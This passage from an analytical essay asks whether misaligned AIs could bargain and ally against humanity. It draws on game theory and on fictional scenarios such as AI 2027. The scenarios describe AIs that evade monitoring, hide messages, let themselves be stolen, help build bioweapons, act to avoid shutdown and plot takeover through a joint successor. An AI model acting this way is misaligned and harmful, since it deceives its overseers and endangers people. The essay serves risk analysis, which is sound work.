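The coin flip also becomes less attractive as more AIs compete for control. Twenty equally strong AIs would each have a 5 percent chance of ruling. Even if each valued a rival's rule at 0, the lottery would be worth 5 to each, the same as human control. If each valued a rival's rule at −20, the lottery would be worth 10 among four AIs, 4 among five and −14 among twenty, so five or more AIs would prefer to leave humans in charge.

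TekhneMakre's argument for two AIs therefore doesn't automatically cover the twenty in Yudkowsky's reply. It does cover them if human control is worth nearly nothing to them, if a few of them can win without the others, or if each would be nearly satisfied with a small part of the universe. If each AI valued a twentieth of the universe at 50 and did not mind what the others did with the rest, all twenty would gain by splitting the universe instead of drawing lots.

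Unlike Yudkowsky's reply, the coin flip is a proposal for how to divide the gains, but it doesn't explain why the coin should be fair. At −20, A and B would each accept any chance of ruling above 21 percent, so a stronger AI could demand much better odds than one half. The loser also has no obvious reason to honor the result. The AIs could avoid both problems by fighting each other after defeating humanity instead, since neither would then have to keep a promise.

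### Whether humans could be one of the allies

If any two of the three parties can defeat the third, humans might be one of the two. jacob_cannell argued that, before anyone knows more about the parties, humans and A are just as likely to unite against B as A and B are to unite against humans. Two of the three possible pairs include humans, so if chance alone decided the alliance, humans would be on the winning side two times out of three.

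But equal odds only make sense if nothing is known that would favor one pair. Yudkowsky thought the odds favored cooperation among the AIs, because each could work out roughly how the others were likely to think. In his view, humans could not do that with a superintelligence, so they could not take part. If they could, he added, they could bargain with a single AI and would not need an elaborate arrangement of many.

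jacob_cannell replied that people cooperate all the time without understanding one another that deeply. He also expected AIs to resemble human minds, since companies build them on brain-like principles. And he doubted that all twenty would be completely misaligned. One might want to keep humans alive but take away their pleasure, while another wanted to keep them alive and increase it. These two could agree to keep humans alive and leave their pleasure alone. AIs of this kind might find one another by proving facts about their goals cryptographically, and then form an alliance that protected humanity, as the Allies had united against the Axis in the Second World War.

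Another commenter could still picture the twenty AIs killing everyone at once and dividing up the universe, though the result might now include a little that a human would like. jacob_cannell put little weight on humans staying in charge. His alliance also depends on some AIs caring about humans, so it offers little help if every AI is indifferent to them.

It would also face a problem he raises elsewhere. He doubts that one AI has any practical way to confirm that another is really running the code it shows. A cryptographic proof about a program's goals is of limited use if a different program is making the decisions. If he is right, two misaligned AIs would have trouble verifying a deal against humans, but the AIs on humanity's side would have the same trouble identifying one another.

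### Who can bargain with whom

Ruthenis's 2023 essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gave a more ordinary reason why humans would be left out. Powerful parties that hate each other often exploit weaker ones together, as rival colonial powers did, without any loyalty to each other. Ruthenis argued that they can do this because they communicate with each other faster and more precisely than the weak can with anyone.

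Suppose humans offer A a reward for betraying B. A takes the offer seriously, but A and B have thousands of exchanges about other matters before humans can speak to A again. A hints at the human offer to get a concession from B. This makes B suspicious, so betraying it would be harder and worth less to A. B also starts making its own offers and can answer each objection at once, while the humans are still waiting for a reply to their first proposal. B can also offer more. Ruthenis compares two extra paperclips from humans with another star system that A might get from B in exchange for covering for B.

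Ruthenis also describes three suspects whom the police question separately. Two of them know each other well enough to guess what alibi the other will invent. They have nothing against the third, but they and he can't predict each other's stories, so his stands out as a lie. Similarly, AIs that reason alike might agree to conspire without communicating. Each AI would decide to join the others and then divide the gains honestly, and would expect them to decide the same. But they can divide the gains honestly only if they already agree on what the honest shares are. That is harder than agreeing on an alibi, because each AI cares a great deal about who gets 70 percent, while the suspects have no reason to care which café they say they were in.

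The argument from faster communication does apply to dividing the gains, because AIs that communicate faster can haggle faster. Two AIs that toss coins until they settle on the same plan run less risk of discovery if each round takes a moment. They can also write more detailed terms than humans could. But speed also lets each AI commit sooner to taking 60 percent of the gains, and it doesn't help once both have irrevocably done so.

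Ruthenis's argument also depends on the AIs being able to communicate. One critic of the essay replied that software services usually handle a single request and then erase everything about it. An AI that works this way might assess a hospital patient's treatment and, milliseconds later, the stability of a building, without knowing who had asked or whether anyone was watching. It would have little chance to negotiate with other AIs over how to divide the galaxy. Ruthenis had suggested that AIs allowed to communicate at all could hide messages in odd phrasing or unusual programming habits. Humans could assign another AI to find and report these messages, but that AI would have to read them, and the sender might persuade it to change sides.

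If developers could block such messages, two AIs would struggle to agree that one gets 43 percent and the other 57. But each might still work out that the other would rather defeat humans now and fight over the universe later. Blocking messages would do much less to stop that kind of alliance, unless the AIs also had to talk to plan or time the attack.

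## Bargaining rules for AIs that disagree about fair shares

Suppose humans can't block the messages, and A and B can talk for as long as they like. In the two-plan game, where one AI gets 0.7 and the other 0.3, tossing coins until they matched let them agree before humans found them about 91 percent of the time. But this worked only if the AI whose coin came up "concede" accepted 0.3. If neither AI will accept 0.3, each can wait for the other to give in.

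### The cost of holding out

While the AIs wait, humans may discover the plot, which would leave both AIs with 0. Suppose discovery happens at a constant rate d, such as 1 percent per day. At any moment, either AI can end the standoff by conceding, which gives it 0.3 and the other 0.7.

If A knew that B was about to concede, A would wait. If A knew that B would never concede, A would concede at once. So if both are to hold out for a while, neither can be sure when the other will quit. Let c be the rate at which B concedes. Over a short time dt, waiting gives A a chance c dt of getting 0.7 instead of 0.3, which is worth 0.4c dt. It also carries a risk d dt of losing the 0.3 that A could have had, which costs 0.3d dt. A is indifferent between waiting and conceding when these are equal:

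0.4c = 0.3d, so c = 0.75d.

By the same reasoning, A also concedes at the rate 0.75d. The chance that discovery comes before either concession is therefore

d / (d + 0.75d + 0.75d) = 1 / 2.5 = 0.4.

Humans' chance of winning does not depend on d, their daily chance of discovering the plot, because closer surveillance makes the AIs settle sooner. The standoff lasts 40 days on average if d is 1 percent and four days if it is 10 percent. Humans win 40 percent of the time in both cases.

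The 0.4 is also the gap between the two shares. If the larger share is s and the smaller is 1 − s, discovery comes first with probability 2s − 1. Shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give humans a 20 percent chance, and shares of 0.52 and 0.48 give them 4 percent.

This calculation assumes that the AIs mind delay only because it risks discovery. If they also discounted future gains at the rate d, they would concede twice as fast, and discovery would come first only 25 percent of the time. The calculation also assumes that both AIs follow the same strategy. In another equilibrium, B expects A never to give in, so B concedes immediately and humans have no chance to discover them.

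*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) uses a similar model to study treaties. Two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, then have to keep each other from cheating on it. Earlier scholars had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because the threat of later retaliation deters cheating. Fearon agrees that the threat deters cheating, but shows that caring about the future also makes states bargain harder over the terms, because the better deal is worth more if it lasts longer and they lose less by waiting a day. As the states' discount rate approaches zero, the expected delay grows without limit.

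Two AIs dividing the universe would have an extremely long future to bargain over. Fearon's argument suggests that they would hold out for a long time unless something such as the risk of discovery hurried them.

The most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. Fearon notes that when parties can offer any split and know each other's payoffs, standard models typically predict immediate agreement, however patient the parties are. A and B could then settle on about 0.5 each, and humans would gain nothing from the dispute. But he also cites a result by Abreu and Gul that if each party is unsure of the other's bargaining strategy, the outcome comes to resemble a standoff as the time between offers shrinks, almost regardless of the rules for making offers. Exchanging offers faster therefore might not help AIs that suspect each other of being unable to back down.

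### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

An AI has less reason to claim a large share if the claim won't benefit it. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky proposed a rule with this effect. In his example, two agents get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. One offers a deal that gives it 14 and the other 9. Although 9 is better than 8, an agent that accepts can expect the same offer from anyone able to predict its behavior, so Yudkowsky would refuse. But he would accept a deal that gave him 10 and the other agent 11. The other agent would have had 12 under the deal he considers fair, so it hasn't profited from its different idea of fairness.

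Yudkowsky later stated the rule in terms of probability, saying that an agent should accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are dividing 100, and each sincerely believes it deserves 60. A proposes to keep 60. B thinks A deserves only 40, so B accepts with a probability slightly below 40/60. A's expected share is then slightly less than 40, and the talks fail slightly more than a third of the time. If each AI thought it deserved 52, B could accept with a probability of almost 48/52, and the talks would fail about 8 percent of the time.

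| What each AI claims | Humans discover a standoff first | Talks fail under Yudkowsky's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 4% | At least 8% |
| 55 | 10% | At least 18% |
| 60 | 20% | At least 33% |
| 70 | 40% | At least 57% |

Given the same claims, talks fail more often under the rule than in a standoff. But an AI facing the rule has no reason to exaggerate, so the remaining failures come from honest disagreement about what is fair.

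Bargaining theory offers several standards of fairness, and comparing them helps show how large an honest disagreement could be. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. In the earlier version of the two-plan game where plan Y is wasteful, X gives A 0.7 and B 0.3, while Y gives A 0.3 and B only 0.5. If the AIs can choose between the plans with a weighted coin, the Nash solution gives A an expected 0.65 and B 0.325, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 0.535 and B 0.382.

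A would therefore prefer the Nash solution, and B would prefer the other. If each AI insisted on its preferred standard and followed Yudkowsky's rule, the talks would fail at least 15 to 18 percent of the time, depending on who made the offer. This could happen even if both AIs were reasonable, since both standards are respectable. AIs that had learned the same standard would avoid the problem.

The rule works only if a refusal is final. If B made a fresh random choice each time, A could propose to keep 60, propose it again if B refused, and succeed almost eight times in nine. A would then expect about 53, well above the 40 that B considers fair for A.

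B must also allow for what A gets if the talks fail, as Yudkowsky notes. The better A's life would be under human control, the more often B must refuse. If that life is worth 5 to A, for example, B has to accept less than 64 percent of the time instead of 67 percent.

One commenter on the 2013 essay suggested avoiding these failures by giving each party what the other thinks it deserves. If two AIs each claim 60 percent of the gains, each gets 40 percent and the remaining 20 percent is wasted. Neither can raise its own share by claiming more, and they always reach a deal. Another commenter objected that an AI could threaten to lower its opinion of what the other deserves, since it would lose nothing by carrying out the threat.

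After defeating humanity, misaligned AIs would have little reason to leave a fifth of the universe unused. If they expected to split the remainder equally, they would again gain by exaggerating their claims. For example, an AI that claimed 60 against one that claimed 50 would get 50 at first and 5 more from the remainder, leaving the other AI with 45.

### Commitments made too early

Yudkowsky's rule requires B to sometimes refuse 40, even though refusing leaves it with nothing. If A doubts that B will refuse, A has a reason to demand 60 anyway. B therefore wants to bind itself to the rule, and to let A know, before A makes a demand. But A has the same reason to bind itself to demanding 60 before it learns anything about B.

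Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions make threats when they expect the target to give in, and they give in to threats they believe. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does, so each wants to commit as early as possible, even before it has thought carefully. Who counts as first depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment, and that isn't always the one that committed later.

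In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs bind themselves to punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. People seldom make such commitments, but Kokotajlo points out that they can't rewrite their own minds, whereas an AI might only have to change its code. He isn't certain that the problem is serious.

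Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents would have such a race. If B accepts a demand for 60 less than two-thirds of the time, A gains nothing by making that demand early. This is a good answer for an AI whose opponent is trying to exploit it, but it doesn't help two AIs that have both committed to the rule and disagree about the fair share.

AIs might also make conditional commitments, like programs that cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma after reading each other's code. But DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that this doesn't solve the harder problem of choosing among efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently.

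DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) sets out a general two-phase model of how this might go. In the first phase, each AI can bind itself to limits on how it will bargain, choose whether to find out what the other has done, and wait while it prepares, for example by thinking longer or getting better at making commitments. The second phase begins once each AI knows which program the other will use to bargain. The programs then make their demands, and the AIs either divide the prize or do whatever they had said they would do if the talks failed. For example, one AI's program might demand everything if it can prove that the other's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

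DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why even AIs that can make conditional commitments might end up with incompatible demands. It does not assume, as most bargaining theory would, that A and B reach an equilibrium, with each making the best reply to the other's actual program.

B could avoid a clash by looking at A's program before choosing its own, but A can write a program that demands more from an AI that has looked. Suppose looking would leave B with 20. If B commits to 60 without looking, it gets 60 if A's program leaves at least that much and 0 otherwise. B then does better on average by not looking if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that A's program leaves at least 60. A program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash has the same drawback, since A can write one that exploits any such program.

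B could also hope that A reasons exactly as it does. DiGiovanni replies that two AIs may share a theory of how to make decisions and still describe the problem differently or notice different evidence. He suggests that rational agents may fall into several clusters, and that agents can accurately predict only others in their own cluster. Past behavior may not improve these predictions much, because the AIs will have learned about each other in dealings with much lower stakes. If models from different companies remain as similar as some current findings suggest, most of them might belong to one cluster, and clashes would be less likely.

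Like Torges's regress argument, DiGiovanni's model doesn't show that disagreement is likely, and it doesn't estimate the probability. It also leaves out private information and promises that others can't fully trust, both of which could cause further failures.

### Making a breakdown less costly

If the AIs can't rule out a clash, they might at least agree to make it less damaging. For this purpose, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed *safe Pareto improvements*, changes in how the parties bargain that leave each at least as well off as before, whatever their original strategies were.

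The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AIs, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. The agenda gives two examples. In one, the AIs bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if the talks fail, they simulate a war and accept its result instead of fighting a real one. In the other, an AI gives its successor a *surrogate goal*, a new goal that the successor cares about slightly more than the original one, such as preventing anyone from making a certain harmless pattern. Anyone who wants to threaten the successor will then threaten to make the pattern, and if they carry out the threat, little of real value is lost.

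Either method can benefit the AIs even if they disagree about what is fair. Each can keep demanding 60, and although their demands still conflict, the consequences are milder.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) examines programs that can renegotiate. Each program first bargains as it would have anyway. If their demands are incompatible and both are willing to renegotiate, each proposes alternatives and they adopt one that both proposed. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party prefers to use such a program. Each is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one in which neither party could gain without the other losing, but renegotiation doesn't guarantee more than that.

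In the original two-plan game, the minimum is 0.3. Two AIs that both insisted on their favorite plan would therefore get at least 0.3 each instead of 0. They could carry out plan X, for example, and destroy part of A's gains. This would be bad for humans, because a clash that would have prevented the attack would now only waste some of the AIs' gains from it.

The guarantee is much weaker if the AIs can divide the universe in any proportion. One efficient outcome then gives B everything, so A's guaranteed minimum is nothing. Renegotiation might still save the AIs from a war that would leave both worse off than surrender, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will form an alliance.

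Making breakdowns less harmful can also encourage larger demands. For the siblings with the inherited house, demanding 60 was the better choice only if the other sibling was more than two-thirds likely to demand 40. If a clash had left each with 30 instead of nothing, a chance of more than one-third would have been enough.

DiGiovanni recognizes this danger and says an AI may agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if the other's demands would be the same whether or not it took part. The AIs may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. One might want a simulated war and the other a coin toss, which would recreate the original dispute on a smaller scale. DiGiovanni still expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but he isn't certain they will.

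### Lotteries and joint successors

A simulated war is a kind of lottery whose odds depend on each side's chance of winning a real one. In the earlier example of a war that A would win 70 percent of the time and that would destroy 40 percent of the prize, A expected 0.42 of the prize from fighting and B expected 0.18. Both would therefore prefer a lottery for the whole prize that gives A any chance between 42 and 82 percent, a range as wide as the share the war would destroy. A can argue for 70 percent because that matches its chance of winning a war, and B can argue for 50 percent because that treats them equally. The lottery avoids the destruction and works even if the prize can't be divided, but they still have to agree on the odds.

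The range can disappear if each AI overestimates its own strength. Suppose A thinks it would win a war 80 percent of the time, while B puts its own chance at 60 percent. If war would destroy 40 percent of the prize, A expects to get 0.48 of the prize by fighting and B expects 0.36, so both would still accept a lottery with suitable odds. If war would destroy only 10 percent, they expect 0.72 and 0.54, which add up to more than 1, so no lottery would satisfy both. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Collaborative game specification* makes the related point that safe Pareto improvements seem to require a common model of the situation, which real agents may lack.

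The AIs don't need a trusted referee to draw the lottery result. They could all use the same natural source of randomness, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) note in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*. The paper also shows that if AIs could make commitments and reveal private information on condition that others did the same, any feasible division could be an equilibrium, as long as each party got at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to punish it. A and B could then carry out a lottery at 50 percent, 70 percent or many other odds, but they would still need a way to choose the odds.

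If the AIs can't enforce the lottery's result, the stronger one may attack if it loses. If A has a 70 percent chance of winning the lottery and the same chance of winning a war afterward, it would end up in control 91 percent of the time. B would then have little reason to take part.

A joint successor could solve this problem, because once it holds all the resources, neither AI can take back what it has lost. But the AIs have to give it instructions, which DiGiovanni's 2026 model includes among the things that AIs might bargain over. Even a seemingly obvious instruction, such as "Give us equal weight", has no definite meaning until they agree on how to measure what each of them wants.

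Suppose two AIs, A and B, each get satisfaction that grows with the square root of their share of the galaxies, so that four times as many galaxies are worth only twice as much. A successor that maximizes the sum of their satisfaction gives each half if it weights them equally. If it gives A a weight of 60 percent and B 40 percent, A gets about 69 percent of the galaxies. If the weights are equal but B measures its satisfaction on a scale with numbers twice as large, B gets 80 percent. And if both AIs value every additional galaxy as much as the last, the successor gives everything to whichever has the larger weight. The AIs could avoid these results by telling the successor to enforce fixed shares, but they would still have to agree on what those shares should be.

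The two AIs could also leave the decision to the successor, telling it to study both of them and work out a fair division. If neither could predict the answer, this would be much like agreeing to a coin toss. But each would try to predict the successor's decision and press for instructions that favored itself. As with the cake machine, they would find it easiest to agree early, before either had worked out which instructions would give it more.

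## A 2026 scenario in which rival AIs split the universe

In two detailed stories about the near future, rival AIs build a joint successor to settle who gets what. The more recent one, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), follows two misaligned AIs that become allies, conclude that they would probably fail to defeat humanity, and bargain for most of space instead. Steven Veld wrote it with help from the Project, which publishes forecasts about AI and includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who described the commitment races problem.

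Veld invented the events, so the story can't show how often real AIs would reach such a deal. But he had to decide who agrees to what and when, and he gives reasons that readers can check.

### Allies before they agree on shares

In the story, the leading American AI, Agent-4, is misaligned and fears that its developers will shut it down. It helps run their computer security, which allows it to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. A Chinese company tells its own AI, Deep-1, to study the copy. Deep-1 is also misaligned. It gets around the company's monitoring, talks to Agent-4, and agrees to merge operations with it. Hundreds of thousands of copies of the two AIs then work side by side throughout the company. Agent-4's insights make Deep-1 so much more capable that the company renames it Deep-2.

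The United States has far more computing power than China, so each AI would probably end up powerless without the other. They intend to split the gains, but the story doesn't mention any shares until two months after the merger. They can start helping each other without first settling who gets what, just as AIs could attack together before dividing the gains.

In replies to readers on the AI Futures Project's blog, Veld explained that Deep-1 could also have tried to learn from Agent-4 without its consent, by analyzing its inner workings or by making copies of it do research. The analysis would have been slow, and borrowing Agent-4's abilities might have changed Deep-1's own goals. The copies could have deliberately done poor work. Agent-4 could also escape to other computers, so it could insist on full cooperation or none.

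That is a take-it-or-leave-it demand, and it works only if Deep-1 can't make a tougher one. Veld wasn't sure about the game theory and said that Deep-1 might have a stronger bargaining position than he thought. He also agreed with a reader that a more gradual merger would have been more rational. He said that if he could expand one part of the scenario, he would choose this one, which is where two misaligned AIs first have to reach an agreement.

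### How they arrive at 50, 25 and 25

By late November 2027 in the story, Deep-2 controls much of China's military technology. More than a dozen countries are using Agent-4, and many have put it in charge of drones and missiles. Agent-4 has helped terrorist groups start making deadly viruses. But the two AIs think they have only a 10 percent chance of taking over. If they wait, the United States will pull ahead by improving its own AI, Elara-3, which is aligned. They hope for a world war, but the United States responds to an Iranian attack with restraint, so they offer Elara-3 a deal.

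Under the deal, Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth. Deep-2 gets 50 percent of the rest of the universe, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get 25 percent each, with Elara-3 taking its share on behalf of the United States and its allies. According to the AI Futures Project, Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government, which is much stronger than any government that uses Agent-4. Elara-3's side would probably win a war, but Elara-3 accepts a quarter because a war would kill many people and because, like the humans it represents, it would rather have less than risk losing everything.

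Elara-3 also has to believe the threat. One reader objected that the AIs would have to reveal their hidden weapons. Veld replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that the AIs planned to strike immediately if they got no deal, so Elara-3 would have little time to use what it learned. The threat is fairly credible because the AIs will soon lose their chance of winning anyway.

Whether Elara-3 would accept a quarter of space depends on how much harm it expects from a war. Suppose its satisfaction grows with the square root of its share, so that all of space is worth 100 to it and a quarter is worth 50. If a war gave it a 90 percent chance of getting everything and did no other harm, the war would be worth 90, and Elara-3 would refuse any share below 81 percent. It would accept 25 percent only if the deaths and destruction lowered the war's value by at least 40 points, which they might well do,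 since the weapons include engineered viruses.

But Elara-3 could get more than the lowest share it would accept. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 value every galaxy equally, attacking is worth 10 percent of space to them, so they would gain from any deal that gave them a combined share of more than 10 percent. If a war is worth 50 to Elara-3, the Nash solution gives it about 55 percent and leaves 45 percent for the other two. Elara-3's share would fall to 25 percent only if it would rather give up all of space and keep Earth in peace than fight a war it would probably win. Some people might feel that way, but Veld doesn't say Elara-3 does.

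In the story, the misaligned AIs agree at once to split their 75 percent two to one, but that split is also open to dispute. Agent-4 could argue that Deep-2 would have had no chance without Agent-4's insights, and that they should share equally. If Agent-4 followed Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers, it would reject Deep-2's demand for 50 percent slightly more than a quarter of the time, causing the talks to fail.

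If shares depend on power, allies also have a reason to withhold help from each other. Agent-4 is much more capable than Deep-2 when they meet. Within weeks, Agent-4's insights have made Deep-2 almost as capable, and the Chinese company has frozen its copies of Agent-4. Agent-4 has therefore given away much of its bargaining power before the two discuss shares. A more careful AI might have demanded a binding promise of its share first, and then dividing the gains would have been an obstacle to the alliance from the start.

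Elara-3 never tries to win over just one of the two, though an offer of 30 percent would have beaten Agent-4's 25.

### Guarding against betrayal

Veld writes that the best policy for each misaligned AI would be to "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". Neither AI can seize power alone during the merger. Agent-4 is more capable, but the Chinese company's staff trust Deep-1 more and would probably shut Agent-4 down if Deep-1 asked. Deep-1 can't keep up with the Americans without Agent-4. The two AIs can work together without trusting each other's promises as long as they need each other.

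This isn't enough to protect the deal with Elara-3. Elara-3 could become superintelligent and easily defeat the other two AIs, or, less probably, the other two could develop decisive weapons first. All three therefore want a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the shares. Consensus-1 would have to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 would take nearly a year.

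Until then, the parties rely on inspection. Governments sign an arms control treaty and shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. They cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a new AI, and they search for hidden data centers and biological weapons labs. The economy suffers badly. Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host countries only about the treaty.

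*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* accepted that AIs couldn't build a joint successor while humans were still around. In Veld's story, humans help them build it because most of the governments involved think its only job is to enforce the treaty. This is a plausible way around the problem, but it requires humans to want a treaty for their own reasons and not notice the new AI's other purpose.

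Even at the end of the process, the three AIs are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will honor the deal. Veld notes that the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed, and that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would then have attempted a takeover. He chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo, commenting on the scenario for the AI Futures Project, found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, although he had often seen similar things happen in the group's role-playing exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out.

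### Two earlier deals

Veld took the idea of Consensus-1 from AI 2027, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and others. That scenario has two endings, and in both an American AI makes a deal with a Chinese one.

In the "race" ending, both AIs are misaligned. In 2028, they agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both gain control of new factories and arms. In 2029, they propose a peace treaty that will replace them with a new AI, Consensus-1. The two governments believe Consensus-1 will serve the people of both countries, but it pursues a compromise between the AIs' goals. In 2030, it kills almost everyone.

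The division never delays these AIs, but AI 2027 doesn't say what either of them gets. According to a note, the Chinese AI's goals may be somewhat different and Consensus-1 represents them too, but AI 2027 leaves out the details because "it didn't seem important". Leaving them out may be reasonable if the two sets of goals are nearly the same. If they aren't, AI 2027 assumes that the AIs would settle the division without trouble.

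In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 gets most of space because it and the United States are more powerful, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will also accept the overthrow of the Chinese government for a few extra percent.

| Deal | Misaligned parties | Aligned party | Shares of space |
|---|---|---|---|
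| 2026 scenario | Deep-2, Agent-4 | Elara-3 | 50, 25 and 25 percent |
| AI 2027, race ending | Agent-5, DeepCent-2 | None | Not stated |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | DeepCent-2 | Safer-4 | Most to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 |

Relative power is supposed to guide the shares, but its effect varies. The stronger side gets most of space in the slowdown ending but only a quarter in Veld's scenario, where its fear of war reduces its share. AI 2027 describes the method in the slowdown ending as something like "a game-theoretic calculation". This fits both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which can give different splits.

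AI 2027 explains in more detail how the parties could switch to a joint successor without trusting each other. Both sides replace their chips a few at a time, at the same pace. If one side breaks the deal after both have replaced 30 percent, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own computers that now enforce the treaty, as well as all of the other side's. If the two sides started with 100 units of computing power each, the traitor has 70 units against 130.

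The method protects a weaker party less well. Earlier in the slowdown ending, the American company has five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. If that ratio still held and strength depended only on computing power, the American side could break the deal and still have the larger force until it had replaced 40 percent of its chips. The authors suggest replacing the most important chips first, which would shorten the dangerous period.

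Veld borrowed Consensus-1, so its appearance in both scenarios doesn't make it twice as likely. He tried an ending without it and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He didn't know whether the problems reflected something about the world or only the limits of his imagination.

### Could they build the successor at all?

In a long response to AI 2027, Gatlen agrees that its two misaligned AIs would have reasons to make a deal but doubts that they could carry it out. An AI's values are mixed in with everything else its network has learned, so it may be impossible to extract them and build them into a successor. Gatlen guesses about a 90 percent chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to transfer its own values with over 99 percent accuracy. During that time, humans might become suspicious, or another company might build a stronger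 AI.

This problem is more serious for the race ending than for Veld's scenario. In the race ending, Consensus-1 has to pursue both AIs' goals. In Veld's scenario, it only has to enforce the shares, so it needs to know which galaxies belong to Agent-4 but not what Agent-4 wants to do with them. The AIs would still have to give a very powerful new AI goals that it would keep, which their own developers had failed to do.

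Gatlen also points out that the weaker AI couldn't tell whether the stronger one was rigging the successor. It might therefore demand a larger share to make up for the risk, perhaps more than the stronger AI would give. Gatlen's own example suggests that the stronger AI could offer a large enough share. If the AIs fight, there is a 50 percent chance that both are destroyed, a 40 percent chance that Agent-5 wins and a 10 percent chance that the Chinese AI wins. If both value every galaxy equally, Agent-5 could offer up to 60 percent of space and do no worse than by fighting. The Chinese AI would accept 60 percent unless it thought its chance of actually getting it was less than one in six.

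Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer a kind of Russian roulette to building a successor. It would have a 20 percent chance of deleting Agent-5 and an 80 percent chance of deleting the Chinese AI. Each would be twice as likely to survive as in a fight, and they would not have to combine their values. As with a lottery that replaces a war, they would still have to agree on the odds. Both would gain from any odds that gave Agent-5 between a 40 and a 90 percent chance of surviving. The Chinese AI could ask for an equal split of the 50 percentage points of survival chance they save by not fighting, which would give Agent-5 only a 65 percent chance.

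They would also need to make sure the loser was really deleted, without giving either AI a chance to destroy the other first. Gatlen sees no stronger third party that could do this, and thinks such problems might make any cooperation too difficult. The AIs could build a successor just to carry out the deletion. That should be easier than building one that shared their values, but the weaker AI would still have to worry that the stronger one had rigged it.

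## Humans as a rival bidder

A weaker AI that expects its partner to cheat could tell humans about the plot and ask for a reward. That reward would be its *outside offer*, meaning what a party could get by leaving a coalition and joining someone else. If humans offer enough, they may be able to break up the alliance before it attacks.

### Why AIs might not side with humans

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (July 2025) is Daniel Kokotajlo's repost of a critique of AI 2027 by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Buterin hoped that many independent defenses could hold off the scenario's misaligned AIs. In the comments, the researcher Lukas Finnveden objected that AIs with entirely different origins might all be misaligned and might join forces to overthrow humanity. Tom Davidson, another researcher, asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. He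 argued that a single defector could expose all the other AIs, and that humans can make their offers openly.

Finnveden favored offering deals to AIs, but he didn't expect deals to prevent a takeover reliably if the AIs were far smarter than humans, widely deployed and hungry for resources. Such AIs would probably find some way to communicate. Humans seemed unlikely to credibly offer them a large share of all future resources. And once the AIs were capable enough, humans probably couldn't tell which of their accusations against one another were true.

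Davidson replied that AIs would communicate no better with each other than with humans, although Ruthenis's point about speed counts against this. He thought humans were better placed to make promises, because they have legal institutions they are committed to upholding. AIs planning a takeover would be breaking the law and lying to humans, which gives them less reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after undermining the rule of law.

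Finnveden answered that the AIs would try to make sure each still had some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises. Each might control its own weapons factories, for example. He said he would find a coordinated takeover meaningfully less likely if Davidson could show that arranging this was very difficult. It may be difficult, since the AIs would have to agree on who controls which factories before they had won.

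Finnveden conceded that his case wasn't certain and that an AI with modest wants wouldn't need a large share. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually be competent enough to make useful deals, while humans might not be. Even if the necessary offers would prevent a takeover, Finnveden thought there was a less than 50% chance that humans would make them. Davidson thought a few people might be enough to make an offer, but Finnveden replied that they couldn't give an AI weapons or hard-to-revoke legal rights without a government's help.

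They also disagreed about whether humans could check an informer's story. One proposed method is debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge. Finnveden expected it to fail eventually, because an AI may know things that humans can't check, or make an argument with a flaw that nobody can find. Davidson thought some evidence would be simple, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of the company's computers. He granted that the AIs might choose only plots too complicated for an informer to explain, but this would leave them fewer options.

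Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario in which humans succeed this way. Kokotajlo also described a more basic obstacle. In AI 2027, the company's leaders trust their AI, so they have no reason to bid against a plot they don't see. A standing offer, made before anyone suspects a plot, would partly solve this problem.

### Why every deal can be outbid

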